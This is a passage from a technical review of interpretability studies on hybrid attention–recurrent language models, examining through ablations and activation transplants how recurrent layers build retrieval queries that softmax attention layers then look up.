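| Falcon-H1-0.5B | Mamba-2 paths | 22.4% | 26.5% | 295 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | Attention paths | 22.8% | 36.9% | 17.7 |

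Removing either component reduced MMLU accuracy to chance, so that benchmark can't show which component matters more. Removing the recurrent component raised perplexity much more than removing attention did. The Falcon comparison is cleaner than the Qwen one because each block lost one path and kept everything else. In Qwen, the researchers skipped whole layers, including their feed-forward parts, and there are three times as many recurrent layers as attention layers.

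Borobia and colleagues also removed 18 random layers from Qwen, which lowered average benchmark accuracy to 19.9%. Removing the 18 Gated DeltaNet layers lowered it to 20.2%. The accuracy loss therefore reflects the number of missing layers and is little evidence that their type matters.

They also take perplexity as a sign that the model can better spare its attention layers. Removing the six attention layers gave a perplexity of 625, while removing six random layers gave an average of 41,154. But nearly all of that average comes from one of the five random trials, which removed the model's first layer and reached 204,370. The other four averaged 350, so removing attention did somewhat more damage than a typical random removal that spared the first layer.

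The study didn't include a retrieval task, and its prompts were short. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (Lee, Singh and colleagues, 2026) removed the attention and recurrent layers of Qwen3.5 separately and measured the effect on a retrieval test and on a collection of books. On the retrieval test, removing attention increased the loss by 5.3 and removing the recurrent layers increased it by 1.5. On the books, the increases were 1.3 and 3.7. Attention therefore mattered more for retrieval and the recurrent layers mattered more for ordinary prediction, but removing either one hurt retrieval.

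### Keeping one memory and dropping the other

Removing a layer also removes its processing of the question. A more selective method keeps every layer running and deletes only what one kind of layer has stored from the context. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) ran a hybrid on a context and saved the keys and values of its attention layers and the states of its recurrent layers. They then ran the model on the question with one of these memories intact and the other empty.

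In one task, the context was a dictionary of 15 to 30 entries and the question asked for one value. In another, the context was an instruction such as "Answer only in French", and the question was an ordinary one in English. The table gives accuracy in percent for four of the nine models.

| Model | Dictionary: both memories | Attention memory only | Recurrent memory only | Language: both memories | Attention memory only | Recurrent memory only |
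|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100 | 89 | 0 | 97 | 1 | 70 |
| Olmo Hybrid 7B | 99 | 99 | 0 | 97 | 1 | 72 |
| Jamba2-3B | 59 | 77 | 0 | 63 | 7 | 55 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 100 | 85 | 0 | 96 | 25 | 41 |

With the recurrent memory alone, none of the nine models returned a correct dictionary value. This also held for short dictionaries, so the state can't simply have been too small. With the attention memory alone, most models did not follow the language instruction even though they had stored it. Some could still name the language when asked. Qwen3.5-9B named it correctly in English 90% of the time, but almost never answered in the requested language.

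The pattern was similar when the context assigned a persona, such as a pirate, and a separate language model judged the style of the reply. Qwen3.5-4B scored 49% with the recurrent memory and 14% with the attention memory. The pattern did not hold for Falcon-H1-7B, which scored 25% with the recurrent memory and 29% with the attention memory, or for Falcon-H1-34B, which scored 18% and 33%.

Recurrent memory keeps some information about the items in the context, but not enough to report them exactly. Qwen3.5-4B read lists of related words, such as "bed, rest, pillow, dream", and had to decide whether an associated but absent word, such as "sleep", had been in the list. With only its recurrent memory, it accepted these associated words 87% of the time, compared with 98% for words that were in the list and 10% for unrelated absent words. It also accepted "sunlight" after reading "sunflower" and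 "moonlight" in 32% of cases, compared with 18% when only one half of the word had occurred and 5% when only the other half had. With only its attention memory, it accepted none of the associated words.

Results on natural questions are less extreme. Lee and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-4B on six question-answering datasets with contexts averaging 84,000 tokens. They blocked either attention or the recurrent state from carrying information from the context to the question. The intact model answered 30.2% of questions correctly, compared with 20.2% when only attention could carry the information and 5.1% when only the recurrent state could. The recurrent state mattered more when the answer didn't appear word for word in the context. Attention alone kept 63% of the intact model's accuracy on questions with a verbatim answer and 46% on the others.

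### From "removal destroys retrieval" to "only attention retrieves"

The experiments agree that hybrids cannot look up an arbitrary item in their context without attention. Michalak and Abreu go further and infer that attention alone does the retrieving. That inference needs four more premises:

- Removing attention leaves the later layers working normally.
- The altered model shows what the recurrent layers do in the intact one.
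- If retrieval can't happen without a component, no other component takes part in it.
- A score of zero means no contribution.

Removing attention changes the input of every later layer, as Michalak and Abreu acknowledge. A recurrent layer near the top of the stack may hold the right pair in its state and still fail because the query it needs is no longer in the residual stream. Michalak and Abreu's RecurrentGemma-2B results also show that removing more attention doesn't always do more harm. The score fell to 20% as soon as they began removing heads during both reading and answering, but rose to 69% when they switched off all attention during reading only.

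A control task like the knowledge tests run on Zamba2 can show whether the model still works in general, but not whether the recurrent layers' own lookups survived, because questions about stored knowledge don't require lookups.

The altered model may also be in a state that never occurs in normal use, as Kale and colleagues point out about removal experiments on hybrids. Afendulev and colleagues concede that their own method has this problem, since an intact model never has one memory full and the other empty. Software can introduce another artefact. Many public implementations use a restored recurrent state only when they process one token at a time. If the question arrives as a block of several tokens, they discard the state without an error message, and the model seems to remember nothing. Afendulev and colleagues found this in one model and then checked in every model that the restored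 state changed the output.

One experiment avoided empty memories by combining the attention memory from one context with the recurrent memory from another. Each context had its own dictionary and an instruction to answer in a particular language. In all nine models, nearly every answer gave the dictionary value from the context that supplied the attention memory. In Qwen3.5-4B, every answer was also in the language specified in the other context. The share of answers with both properties was lower in some models, at about 71% in Falcon-H1-34B.

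This is the best evidence that attention supplies the retrieved value, because both memories came from normal processing. But the test shows only which memory determines the final answer when the two disagree. If the recurrent memory had raised the probability of its own value from 1% to 2%, the result would look the same. Kale and colleagues measured such shifts in probability and found that, in some hybrids, recurrent layers above the last attention layer perform lookups.

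The premise about taking part in retrieval is the weakest. When a Jamba model, whose attention layers depend on the Mamba layers for word order, processes "Harry Potter", a Mamba layer may write "Harry" into the residual stream at "Potter". An attention head higher up may then attend to "Potter" when "Harry" appears again. In that case, removing either the attention head or the Mamba layer would ruin the answer. The table shows the predicted effects of removal under three possible arrangements, ignoring side effects.

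| Arrangement | Without attention | Without recurrent layers |
|---|---|---|
| Attention does everything | Fails | Works |
| Recurrent layers prepare the keys or the query, and attention does the lookup | Fails | Fails |
| Either component can do everything | Works | Works |

The 0% scores rule out only the last arrangement. Deciding between the other two requires removing the recurrent layers, which Michalak and Abreu didn't do. Borobia and colleagues found that removing all of them badly damages a model, so a failure at retrieval would be weak evidence that retrieval depends on them. Transplants can change what a recurrent layer passes on without destroying the layer, and in some hybrids they indicate that these layers help form the query.

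Claims that attention is sufficient for retrieval have a similar limit. Five attention heads per layer were enough in Jamba, but all the Mamba layers were still running. In Afendulev and colleagues' experiments, the attention memory alone was nearly sufficient, but the model had computed the keys and values in that memory from a residual stream that already contained the recurrent layers' output. Emptying the recurrent state afterward doesn't remove that contribution.

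Even if the recurrent layers of a trained hybrid don't retrieve, they may be able to learn to. Purely recurrent models such as Falcon-Mamba do retrieve, though less well than Transformers, and in a hybrid the attention layers may leave little training pressure on the recurrent layers to learn. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned hybrids with an extra loss computed from runs in which attention couldn't reach the context, so only the recurrent state could carry it. With the same total training compute as ordinary fine-tuning, this improved average accuracy by 3.9 points in Qwen3.5-4B and 5.2 points in Nemotron-H-4B, mostly on long contexts. The models also answered considerably more questions correctly using only the recurrent state. Ordinary fine-tuning raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy with attention alone from 20.2% to 25.0% but left its accuracy with the recurrent state alone at about 5%.

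## How recurrent-state layers form the query in Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0

The removal experiments show that a hybrid can't look things up without softmax attention, but they don't show what its attention layers need from the layers below. If a prompt ends in "The value of mango is", the last token contains nothing about mangoes, so an earlier layer has to bring information about "mango" to that position before an attention head there can form a query for it. In a Transformer only other attention heads can do this, but in a hybrid the recurrent-state layers could do it too.

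In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) studied two families of sequential hybrids, mainly with transplants, and concluded that recurrent-state layers build the query and softmax attention does the lookup.

### The dictionary task

Each prompt contains eight pairs, such as "cherry=steel" and "mango=wood", followed by a question such as "What is the value of mango?" The researchers also started the model's reply with "The value of mango is" and two asterisks, which open bold type, so the next token should be the value. They drew the keys from 22 words and the values from 20 names of colours and materials, all single tokens. An answer counts as correct if the right value has the highest logit in the whole vocabulary.

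They wrote 100 prompts in this format and 100 in each of two other formats. One presents the dictionary as a bulleted table and rewords the question, and the other puts the value first ("iron is the value of elder").

The main experiments cover four models. Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-9B have three Gated DeltaNet layers for every softmax layer. IBM's Granite 4.0-H models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, called Granite-1B and Granite-7B here, each have 36 Mamba-2 layers and four softmax layers. Each of the four models correctly answered at least 99% of the prompts in the first format.

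Zeng and colleagues treat each run of consecutive recurrent-state layers as a block. Qwen3.5-9B has 32 layers, numbered from 0, and every fourth layer (3, 7, 11, ..., 31) uses softmax attention. Block 0 is therefore layers 0 to 2, and block 4 is layers 16 to 18.

### Retrieval appears at layer 19

To find where the model retrieves the value, the researchers removed its upper layers, as Bick and colleagues had done with Llama, and read a prediction from the last remaining layer. For this test they counted only the dictionary's eight values as possible answers and rescaled accuracy so that 0 means guessing and 1 means the full model's accuracy.

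Qwen3.5-9B scored 0 on retrieval until the kept layers included layer 19, when its score jumped to 0.67. With 24 layers kept, it scored 0.94 on retrieval but 0.47 on six benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, rescaled in the same way. Layer 19 is the reader, the softmax layer at which the model looks up the answer. The layers below the reader were intact in every model that could retrieve, so this test can't show what those layers contribute.

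### Removing and transplanting blocks

To remove a block, Zeng and colleagues set the output of its recurrent-state layers to zero at every token and left the feed-forward networks in place. Besides accuracy, they measured the logit gap, which is the correct value's logit minus that of a wrong value from the same dictionary. They also measured the reader's attention, which is layer 19's attention weight from the final token to the correct dictionary entry.

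They also copied each block's output at the final token from one run (the donor) into another (the host). The two prompts contained the same dictionary but asked about different keys, for example "banana" in the donor and "ginger" in the host. The researchers then checked whether the model gave the value of "banana" in the host run. The table shows the results for the two blocks in Qwen3.5-9B that mattered most.

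| Block | Accuracy without it | Logit gap without it | Reader's attention without it | Answers redirected by transplanting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 0 ("Encode") | 1% | near 0 | 0.06 | 0% |
| Block 4 ("Address") | 100% | 11.6 | 0.06 | 99% |
| Intact model | 100% | 23.8 | 0.83 | |

When the Address block (block 4), just below the reader, was removed, the reader almost stopped attending to the right entry. The model still answered every prompt correctly because the softmax layers at 23 and 27 recovered the answer. Accuracy alone would therefore have suggested that block 4 plays no part in retrieval. Smaller models have less of this redundancy. Removing the corresponding block reduced accuracy to 13% in Qwen3.5-0.8B and to 0% in Granite-1B.

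The transplant gave a much clearer result. Copying the Address block's output made the model answer the donor's question in 97% to 99% of cases, depending on the format. In the first format, the reader gave the donor's entry a weight of 0.78. Transplanting any other block's output had no effect, and neither did transplanting the Address block's output at the dictionary's tokens instead of the final token.

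Testing one layer at a time could easily have missed these effects. In both Qwen models, transplanting a single layer of the Address block never changed the answer, but in Granite-1B, transplanting layer 23 alone redirected 93% of answers.

### What the Encode block supplies

Removing the Encode block destroys retrieval, but its contribution to this task is simple, because the embeddings already contain the information that retrieval needs. The researchers changed an entry from "apple=red" to "apple=yellow", then replaced the Encode block's output at "yellow" with its output at "red" in the original prompt. The model answered "red" 98% of the time. Replacing the token's embedding, the vector that enters the first layer, produced "red" every time, while replacing the output of any other block never did. The results were the same when they swapped two keys.

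Next, they replaced the whole Encode block with a linear map fitted to its inputs and outputs. The map works on each token separately, so it can't move information between tokens. The model still answered every prompt correctly, although its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 10.6 to 44.7.

When they instead set the block's recurrent outputs to zero, perplexity rose to 1,059. A model in this condition can barely predict ordinary text, so its failure at the dictionary task is weak evidence about retrieval in particular. Similarly, in Borobia and colleagues' experiments on Qwen3.5-0.8B, the random removal that included the first layer did by far the most damage. The Encode block is necessary because later layers can't work with raw embeddings, but the evidence doesn't show that it has a specific role in retrieval.

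Zeng and colleagues compare the Encode block to Gather heads, which condense a segment's tokens into one vector, but this comparison doesn't fit their result. The model retrieved perfectly with a map that processes each token separately, and such a map can't combine "mango" and "wood". The model must therefore bind each value to its key in later layers.

### The Address block shapes the query

The reader's attention depends on its query at the final token and its keys at the dictionary's tokens. The Address block could affect either, so the researchers ran Qwen3.5-9B with and without the block, then recomputed the reader's attention using the query from one run and the keys from the other.

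They measure selectivity, the logarithm of the attention on the right entry minus the average logarithm of the attention on the other seven. In the intact model it was 5.45, so the right entry got about 230 times as much attention as a typical other entry. With the keys from the run without the Address block, selectivity was 4.80 (about 120 times), and the right entry still ranked first on every prompt. With the query from that run, selectivity fell to 1.36 (about four times), and the right entry ranked first on only about half the prompts.

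The Address block therefore mostly affects the query. This is like the Q-composition that Elhage and colleagues described between attention heads, except that a recurrent-state layer feeds the attention head. Since the reader's keys hardly depend on the Address block, most of the binding of keys to values must happen between layers 3 and 15. Removing any one of the three recurrent blocks in that range reduced the reader's attention only to between 0.53 and 0.73, so several layers may contribute to the binding. The softmax layers there may also contribute, but the researchers didn't test them.

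### The target is in the recurrent state

The Address block's output at the final token could come from its input at that token or from the state it has built up over earlier tokens. Zeng and colleagues ran the model on all but the final token of each prompt, copied the states of the three Address layers from the donor into the host, and let the host process its own final token. This redirected 99% of the answers. Copying the states of block 0 or block 3 redirected none. Copying the Address block's input at the final token, while leaving the host's state in place, also redirected none.

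The three earlier blocks help prepare this state, but the model doesn't depend on any one of them. The Address block's output still redirected retrieval when the researchers computed it without one of these blocks, but not when they left out all three.

To form the query, the state only has to carry one nearby word to the end of the prompt, not store the dictionary. The word is two tokens before the final one in "The value of mango is" and three tokens before it in the bulleted format. This is far below the capacity limits that make recurrent models fail at copying. The layers' short convolutions might also carry the word over such a short distance, and the paper doesn't report whether the transplanted states included the inputs that the convolutions keep.

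Afendulev and colleagues emptied Qwen3.5-4B's recurrent memory before the question arrived, and the model could still answer most dictionary questions. The state that the model builds from the question also explains this result, because the recurrent-state layers could still read the key in the question and form the query.

### A word, a position or an answer

The transplants show that the Address block's output determines which entry the reader selects, but not how it specifies the entry. The block's output might contain the word "banana", the position of banana's entry in the list, or the value itself. The two Harry Potter contexts at the beginning gave Ron different surnames, but the donor and host here had the same dictionary in the same order, so all three possibilities predict the same result.

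The Address block probably doesn't carry the answer. The model couldn't pick out the value when the researchers cut it off just before layer 19. The transplant also moved the reader's attention to the donor's entry, which would be unnecessary if the block already carried the answer.

It is harder to rule out that the query encodes a position. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) tested 22 Transformers on 29 tasks. They used pairs of prompts in which position and content point to different answers, and copied the residual stream from one prompt to the other. In models that apply the same positional encoding in every attention layer, position accounted for the largest share of the redirected answers, up to 65% in Qwen2.5-72B. In models that vary the encoding between layers, the content of the entries mattered more.

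Kale and colleagues measured the effects of key and position separately in Granite 4.0-H-Micro, a hybrid. A transplanted vector raised the logit of the answer its key pointed to by 1.07, relative to a neutral alternative, and the logit of the answer at the same position by 0.25. Their questions required two lookups, so the proportions may differ in Zeng and colleagues' task, but the address probably consists mainly of the key, with some information about position. Repeating the transplants with the host's dictionary in a different order would test this directly.

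### Swapping blocks between Qwen and Granite

Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0 come from different companies and use different recurrent-state layers. If their Address blocks have the same function, one model's blocks should work in the other.

The two models represent words by different vectors, so the researchers first fitted linear maps that translate one model's activations into the other's. They used ridge regression, a form of least squares that keeps the maps' weights small, and did not change the weights of either model.

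First, they transplanted only the output at the final token. With Qwen3.5-0.8B as the donor and Granite-1B as the host, 98% of the answers followed the donor's question, compared with 100% when Granite-1B was both donor and host. With Granite-1B as the donor and Qwen3.5-0.8B as the host, 91% did, compared with 97% when Qwen3.5-0.8B was both.

In the larger pair, Granite-7B needed two transplants because it looks up the answer at two softmax layers, 25 and 35, with an Address block before each. Transplanting only the first block's output moved layer 25's attention to the donor's entry but redirected no more than 6% of the answers, since layer 35 still looked up the host's key. Transplanting both redirected 90% to 100%. Copying an output from Qwen3.5-9B into both places redirected 99%. Outputs from Granite-7B redirected 83% of Qwen3.5-9B's answers, compared with 92% for outputs from Qwen3.5-9B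 itself.

In a second, harder experiment, the researchers replaced the receiver's Address block with the donor's entire block, which then had to process the receiver's prompt itself. The table gives the receiver's accuracy after this replacement and after three controls.

| Donor | Receiver | No replacement | Linear map only | Donor block, recurrent outputs zeroed | Donor block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
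| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Granite-1B | 1% | 24% | 28% | 92% |
| Granite-1B | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 30% | 28% | 28% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Granite-7B | 0% | 14% | 18% | 94% |
| Granite-7B | Qwen3.5-9B | 35% | 30% | 21% | 46% |

The controls show that neither the fitted maps nor the donor's feed-forward networks are sufficient on their own. The donor's recurrent computation has to move information between tokens.

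In the last row, the researchers measured accuracy directly after layer 19, so that the later softmax layers couldn't repair the damage. The intact Qwen3.5-9B scored 75%. Removing the block lowered accuracy by 40 points, and Granite-7B's two blocks, run one after the other, recovered only 11 of them. Either Granite block alone achieved 34% to 36%, about the same as no replacement. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the computation is harder to move when a model divides it between two blocks with a softmax layer in between. Transfer in the opposite direction worked because a single Qwen block could fill both places in Granite-7B.

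The successful swaps are good evidence that Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 can both do this job, but weaker evidence that the two models learned the same mechanism. The job may only require carrying the most recently mentioned key to the final token, which many recurrent blocks might be able to do. The comparison lacks a control that swaps in a different block from the donor, such as the one before its Address block. If that block worked equally well, the result would reflect a general ability of recurrent-state layers rather than a particular circuit.

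The paper doesn't say which texts supplied the activations for fitting the maps. If the texts were dictionary prompts, the maps might have learned to translate only the task's 22 key words and might fail on others. Testing the maps on keys left out of the fitting would show whether they do.

### From one Address block to several

The researchers repeated the analysis on six Qwen3.5 models, each of which has one softmax layer after every three Gated DeltaNet layers. Five are dense, meaning that every token uses all the weights. The sixth, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token.

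| Model | Address blocks | Softmax layers they guide | Accuracy without them | Answers redirected by transplanting them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 1 | 15, 19, 23 | 6% | 99% |
| 2B | 1 | 15, 19, 23 | 41% | 100% |
| 4B | 1 | 19, 23, 27 | 94% | 70% |
| 9B | 1 | 19, 23, 27 | 92% | 98% |
| 27B | 5 | 39, 43, 51, 59 | 100% | 98% |
| 35B-A3B | 3 | 27, 31, 35 | 34% | 75% |

In models with up to 9 billion parameters, one block guides all three readers. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the first reader passing the query to the later ones through attention. In the two largest models, the first reader does not pass the query on this way, and no single block can redirect the answer. Each block affects only the readers above it. In the 27B model, for example, transplanting the first of the five blocks moved the attention of layers 39 and 43 to the donor's entry, but the attention of layers 51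 and 59 moved only after the researchers also transplanted the last two blocks.

Removal and transplant give different impressions of the trend. In the 4B and 9B models, the recurrent blocks above the Address block carry a weaker signal about the queried key. The Address block's stronger signal determines what the readers look up when the block is present, but after it is removed, the weaker signal is enough for the later readers to find the value. Accuracy after removal therefore mostly measures a model's redundancy, while the transplant measures what controls the lookup in the intact model.

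The claim that the computation spreads out as models get larger depends on two models, which also behave differently without their Address blocks, at 100% and 34%. The researchers leave the comparison of dense and mixture-of-experts models to future work. Granite-7B, another mixture-of-experts model, already needs two blocks although it uses only about 1 billion parameters per token, so size is probably not the only cause.

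### Three scores for one model

The paper reports three accuracies for Qwen3.5-0.8B without its Address block: 13% in the main experiment, 6% in the scaling comparison and 30% in the block swap. The first two don't conflict, because the 13% is for the first prompt format alone and the 6% matches the average of all three formats (13%, 3% and 1%). For Qwen3.5-9B, the three formats gave 100%, 100% and 76%, and the scaling comparison has their average, 92%. The transplant figures for the two models also match their averages. The paper doesn't mention averaging the formats in the scaling comparison, but four matching numbers are unlikely to be a coincidence.

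The 30% probably reflects a different kind of removal. In the main experiment, the researchers set the recurrent outputs to zero and kept the block's feed-forward networks. In the swap, they seem to have removed the entire block, since they list a donor block with zeroed recurrent outputs as a separate control. Removing the entire block oddly did less harm, but feed-forward networks that receive unusual inputs can disturb later layers.

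### Other hybrids

*Who Asks, Who Answers* is a new preprint, and no other group appears to have replicated its experiments. The nearest independent support comes from Kale and colleagues, who studied four hybrids, including Granite 4.0-H-Micro, Nemotron-H and Google's RecurrentGemma, but none from Qwen. They replaced the final-token outputs of selected recurrent-state layers below the reader with outputs from a run with a different key. In all four models, this shifted part of the lookup to the new key and weakened the lookup of the original key. One recurrent-state layer produced the effect in the Granite model, much like layer 23 in Granite-1B, while several layers contributed in the two NVIDIA models.

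The control somewhat weakens the evidence, because replacing nearby recurrent-state layers that seemed unimportant also moved part of the lookup to the new key. In Nemotron-H, this effect was almost as large as that of replacing the selected layers. But only the selected layers were needed to find the original key.

There seems to be no comparable transplant study of Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear or MiniMax-01. The only work on Qwen3-Next is descriptive. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) measured how far back the model's layers read. The softmax layers drew on distant tokens more than the Gated DeltaNet layers did, and the Gated DeltaNet heads were less specialized. This is compatible with the recurrent-state layers passing on recent words such as the queried key, but the study didn't intervene on any layer.

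*On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, the Qwen team's paper on the successor to Qwen3-Next, compares a model with a wider, multi-branch residual stream to an otherwise identical model without one. The first model used the extra width mostly to preserve the output of early Gated DeltaNet layers for softmax layers much higher up. This shows a direct path from recurrent-state layers to softmax layers, but not whether the information ends up in queries, keys or values.

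The closest evidence for the kind of layer in MiniMax-01 comes from small models. In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained hybrids that alternate softmax layers with lightning attention, Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet. The largest had roughly 100 million parameters, not counting embeddings. Restricting the recurrent-state layers to about the last 2,048 tokens barely changed the loss on tokens that depend on distant context, while restricting the softmax layers in the same way raised it sharply.

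The models behaved this way with all three kinds of recurrent-state layer. The restriction wouldn't affect a query that the model builds from a question at the end of the prompt, because the question lies well within 2,048 tokens. But it also wouldn't affect retrieval if the recurrent-state layers contributed nothing to it, so the experiment can't distinguish these possibilities.

Qwen3-Next is the most likely of the three to have an Address block, since it has the same kinds of layer as Qwen3.5 in the same 3:1 ratio. Kimi Linear is also close, with its modified Gated DeltaNet. MiniMax-01 is the most uncertain case. Before the question arrives, the state of its lightning layers contains all eight dictionary keys, and these layers can't clear it in response to the text. Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 can fade the stored keys when the question begins, which should help the queried key stand out.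 MiniMax-01 might have to mark the key another way, perhaps with one of its lower softmax layers.

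## Two-step questions and lookups after the last attention layer

In the dictionary task of Zeng and colleagues, the question contained the key, and the Address block only had to carry it to the final token. Many other questions depend on a key they don't contain. Suppose Alice owns a ball and is in the garden, and a story gives these two facts in separate sentences. To answer where the ball is, a model must first find its owner and then use her name to look up her location.

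Such questions are hard for hybrids in principle. *Improving the Expressive Power of Hybrid Sequence Models via Multi-Hop Retrieval* (Eitan, Yehudai and Maron, 2026) analyzes a block with one softmax attention layer and recurrent-state layers before and after it. The block reads two tables of $n$ entries each, then an input, which it must look up in one table before looking up the result in the other. The paper defines the block's capacity as the precision of its numbers, times the width of its vectors, times one more than the number of recurrent layers after attention. To solve every such problem, this capacity must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{n}$. The attention layer can search the text only once for the final token, and the recurrent layers above it can read only their fixed-size states.

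Real hybrids stack several of these blocks, so one attention layer can find Alice and a later one can find the garden. The bound also allows small tables, so a recurrent layer could do one of the lookups when the text contains only a few facts. Kale and colleagues used transplants to find out which layers do what in released models.

### Telling a key from an answer or a row

Just before a model answers "garden", the vector at the final token might contain the answer itself, the key "Alice", or a pointer to the place in the text where Alice's location appears. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) uses "positional" for retrieval by place in the text and "lexical" for retrieval by the queried word. It also describes a "reflexive" mechanism, which uses a pointer to the answer's own token and fails if that token is missing from the context.

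These possibilities predict different answers in the crossed transplant of Kale and colleagues. The experiment uses two stories, each a list of 17 facts. In the donor story, the question is "Where is the ball?", the ball belongs to Alice, and row 14 places Alice in the office. In the recipient story, the question is about a pen, and the right answer is the bedroom. In that story, Alice is in the garden, Carol is in the hall, and row 14 places Bob in the kitchen.

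The researchers copy the residual stream vector at the donor's final token into the recipient run at the same layer and position, and that run then finishes normally.

| What the copied vector contains | Place that should gain |
|---|---|
| The donor's answer | Office |
| The key "Alice" | Garden |
| A pointer to row 14 | Kitchen |
| None of these | No reason for any place to gain; the hall serves as the reference |

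The recipient story doesn't include a location for the ball's owner, so the model can't reach an answer from "ball" alone. In the pair of prompts that the researchers print in full, the donor's answer, the office, also occurs in the recipient, so a reflexive pointer and a carried answer would both predict the office.

They measure how much the transplant changes each place's logit, then subtract the hall's change to remove any shift common to all places. If the garden's logit rises by 1.5, the kitchen's by 0.7 and the hall's by 0.4, the key effect is 1.1 and the row effect is 0.3. The garden, kitchen and hall swap roles across story pairs, so the model's preference for a particular place can't be mistaken for evidence of a key.

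The ball story is a renamed version of a more abstract task in which three-letter strings such as "NOG" lead to other strings and finally to a number. One variant uses friends and apartment numbers, and another uses objects, owners and places. Most experiments used 200 generated stories. A model had to answer at least 60% of both kinds of prompt correctly to qualify.

### An attention layer turns the key into the answer

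Nemotron-H-8B, an NVIDIA hybrid, has 52 layers, of which 24 are Mamba-2 layers, four are attention layers and the rest are feed-forward. A probe can first read the key "Alice" from the final token's vector at attention layer 29. The key effect then grows to 1.13 at the input of layer 40, the last attention layer, compared with 0.36 for the row. When the researchers transplanted the vector just after layer 40 instead, the key effect was gone and the office effect had risen sharply. So before layer 40 the vector contains mostly a key that the model still has to look up, and after it the answer that the donor run has found.

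The researchers repeated this at every layer of twelve models. For each model, the table shows the layer with the largest jump in the donor's answer, which is where most of the conversion from key to answer happens. Layer numbers start at 0, and the figures are for the task with three-letter strings.

| Model | Type | Converting layer | Key effect at its input | Share of the key effect lost across it | Attention's share of the conversion |
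|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B | Sequential hybrid | 40 | 1.13 | 155% | 95% |
| Nemotron-H-4B | Sequential hybrid | 40 | 0.66 | 169% | 94% |
| Granite 4.0-H-Micro | Sequential hybrid | 35 | 1.07 | 129% | 96% |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | Sequential hybrid | 29 | 0.83 | 56% | 96% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | Sequential hybrid | 33 | 1.06 | 85% | 88% |
| Falcon-H1-3B | Parallel hybrid | 21 | 0.79 | 46% | all |
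| Falcon-H1-7B | Parallel hybrid | 29 | 0.68 | 54% | all |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Transformer | 22 | 0.90 | 49% | all |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Transformer | 36 | 0.63 | 54% | all |
| Mistral-7B | Transformer | 19 | 0.65 | 49% | all |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Transformer | 16 | 1.05 | 24% | all |
| Gemma-2-9B | Transformer | 28 | 0.91 | 49% | all |

In every model, the converting layer contains attention, and the key effect peaks at that layer's input. The presence of attention is trivial for the Transformers and parallel hybrids, because all their layers contain it, but informative for the sequential hybrids, where few layers do. In Nemotron-H-8B, four of the 28 layers that move information between tokens do 95% of the conversion.

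The peak's position is less trivial. The conversion usually spans several layers, so the largest step could easily have come before or after the peak of the key effect. The two coincided in all nine model families, compared with about three expected by chance.

A loss above 100% means that the garden ended up below the hall. The loss was complete only in the three hybrids whose converting layer is also their last attention layer, and partial in those with later attention layers. After the converting layer, a probe could still identify the key from the residual stream in 62% to 86% of stories, compared with a chance rate of one in three, but the rest of the network could no longer use it.

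Three further tests support the claim that the vector contains a key. First, the researchers kept the same donor vector and moved Alice to a different place in the recipient story. In Nemotron-H-8B, the new place ranked first among seven candidates in 86% of cases, so the vector can't simply contain a fixed answer. Second, they separated Alice's fact from its row, and her place still ranked first in 39% of cases, compared with 14% by chance. Third, they replaced the donor with another that shared only one property with it. Sharing only the key multiplied the odds of the key's place by 3.4, while sharing only the answer multiplied them by 0.6 and sharing only the row by 0.5.

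The drop to 39% and the row effect of 0.36 suggest that the vector also carries some information about position. In the Transformer Qwen2.5-7B, the key and row effects are about equal, and in Qwen2.5-14B the row effect is larger. So the conclusion that models look things up by a computed key holds better for the hybrids in this set than for Transformers in general.

### The key handoff

Kale and colleagues call this a handoff, in which recurrent layers carry the key and an attention layer uses it. To find which heads use it, they recorded how the transplant changed the output of each of the 32 heads in Nemotron-H-8B's layer 40. They then added the changes from only eight heads, chosen on separate examples, to an otherwise untouched recipient run. This reproduced nearly all of the key effect, and none of the 255 random sets of eight heads did as well.

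Holding all 32 heads at their original outputs removed the effect. Giving them the outputs they had produced in the donor run also removed it, which shows that the heads use the key to search the recipient's own facts, rather than just passing on something they found in the donor story. How much the effect is concentrated in a few heads varies between models. In Granite 4.0-H-Micro, the best eight heads account for only 69% to 75% of it. Zani and colleagues found a similar concentration by removing heads from RecurrentGemma-2B.

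The output swaps described earlier showed that recurrent layers supply the reader with the key. In Nemotron-H-8B, replacing the outputs of the three selected layers with those from a run with a different key left only 10% of the original lookup, while the same swap in three nearby layers left 72%. When the two runs had the same key and differed only in their answers, the swap did not disrupt the lookup.

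In one hybrid, NVIDIA-Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B (Nemotron-3-Nano-30B in the table), the handoff happens twice. The model converts the key at its last two attention layers, 33 and 42. The key effect falls at layer 33, rises mainly at recurrent layer 37, and falls again at layer 42.

To test whether layer 37 supplies part of the key that layer 42 uses, the researchers first weakened the key by replacing the outputs of the recurrent layers before layer 33 with those from a run in which the object's owner had no stated location. Some of layer 42's lookup of Alice survived. Replacing layer 37's output as well removed 64% of what was left, while replacing layer 39's removed none. Restoring layer 37's output recovered 57% of the loss. The uncertainty is large (the 57% could be anywhere from 31% to 79%), but layer 37 clearly supplies part of the key. The experiment doesn't show whether layer 37 gets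 the key from its own state or from traces in the residual stream.

### Signs of a lookup after attention

The hybrids that Kale and colleagues tested have two to eight recurrent layers above their last attention layer. Nemotron-H-8B has five, all Mamba-2. These layers contribute little to the conversion on tasks with numeric answers, but account for 9% of it on stories about places.

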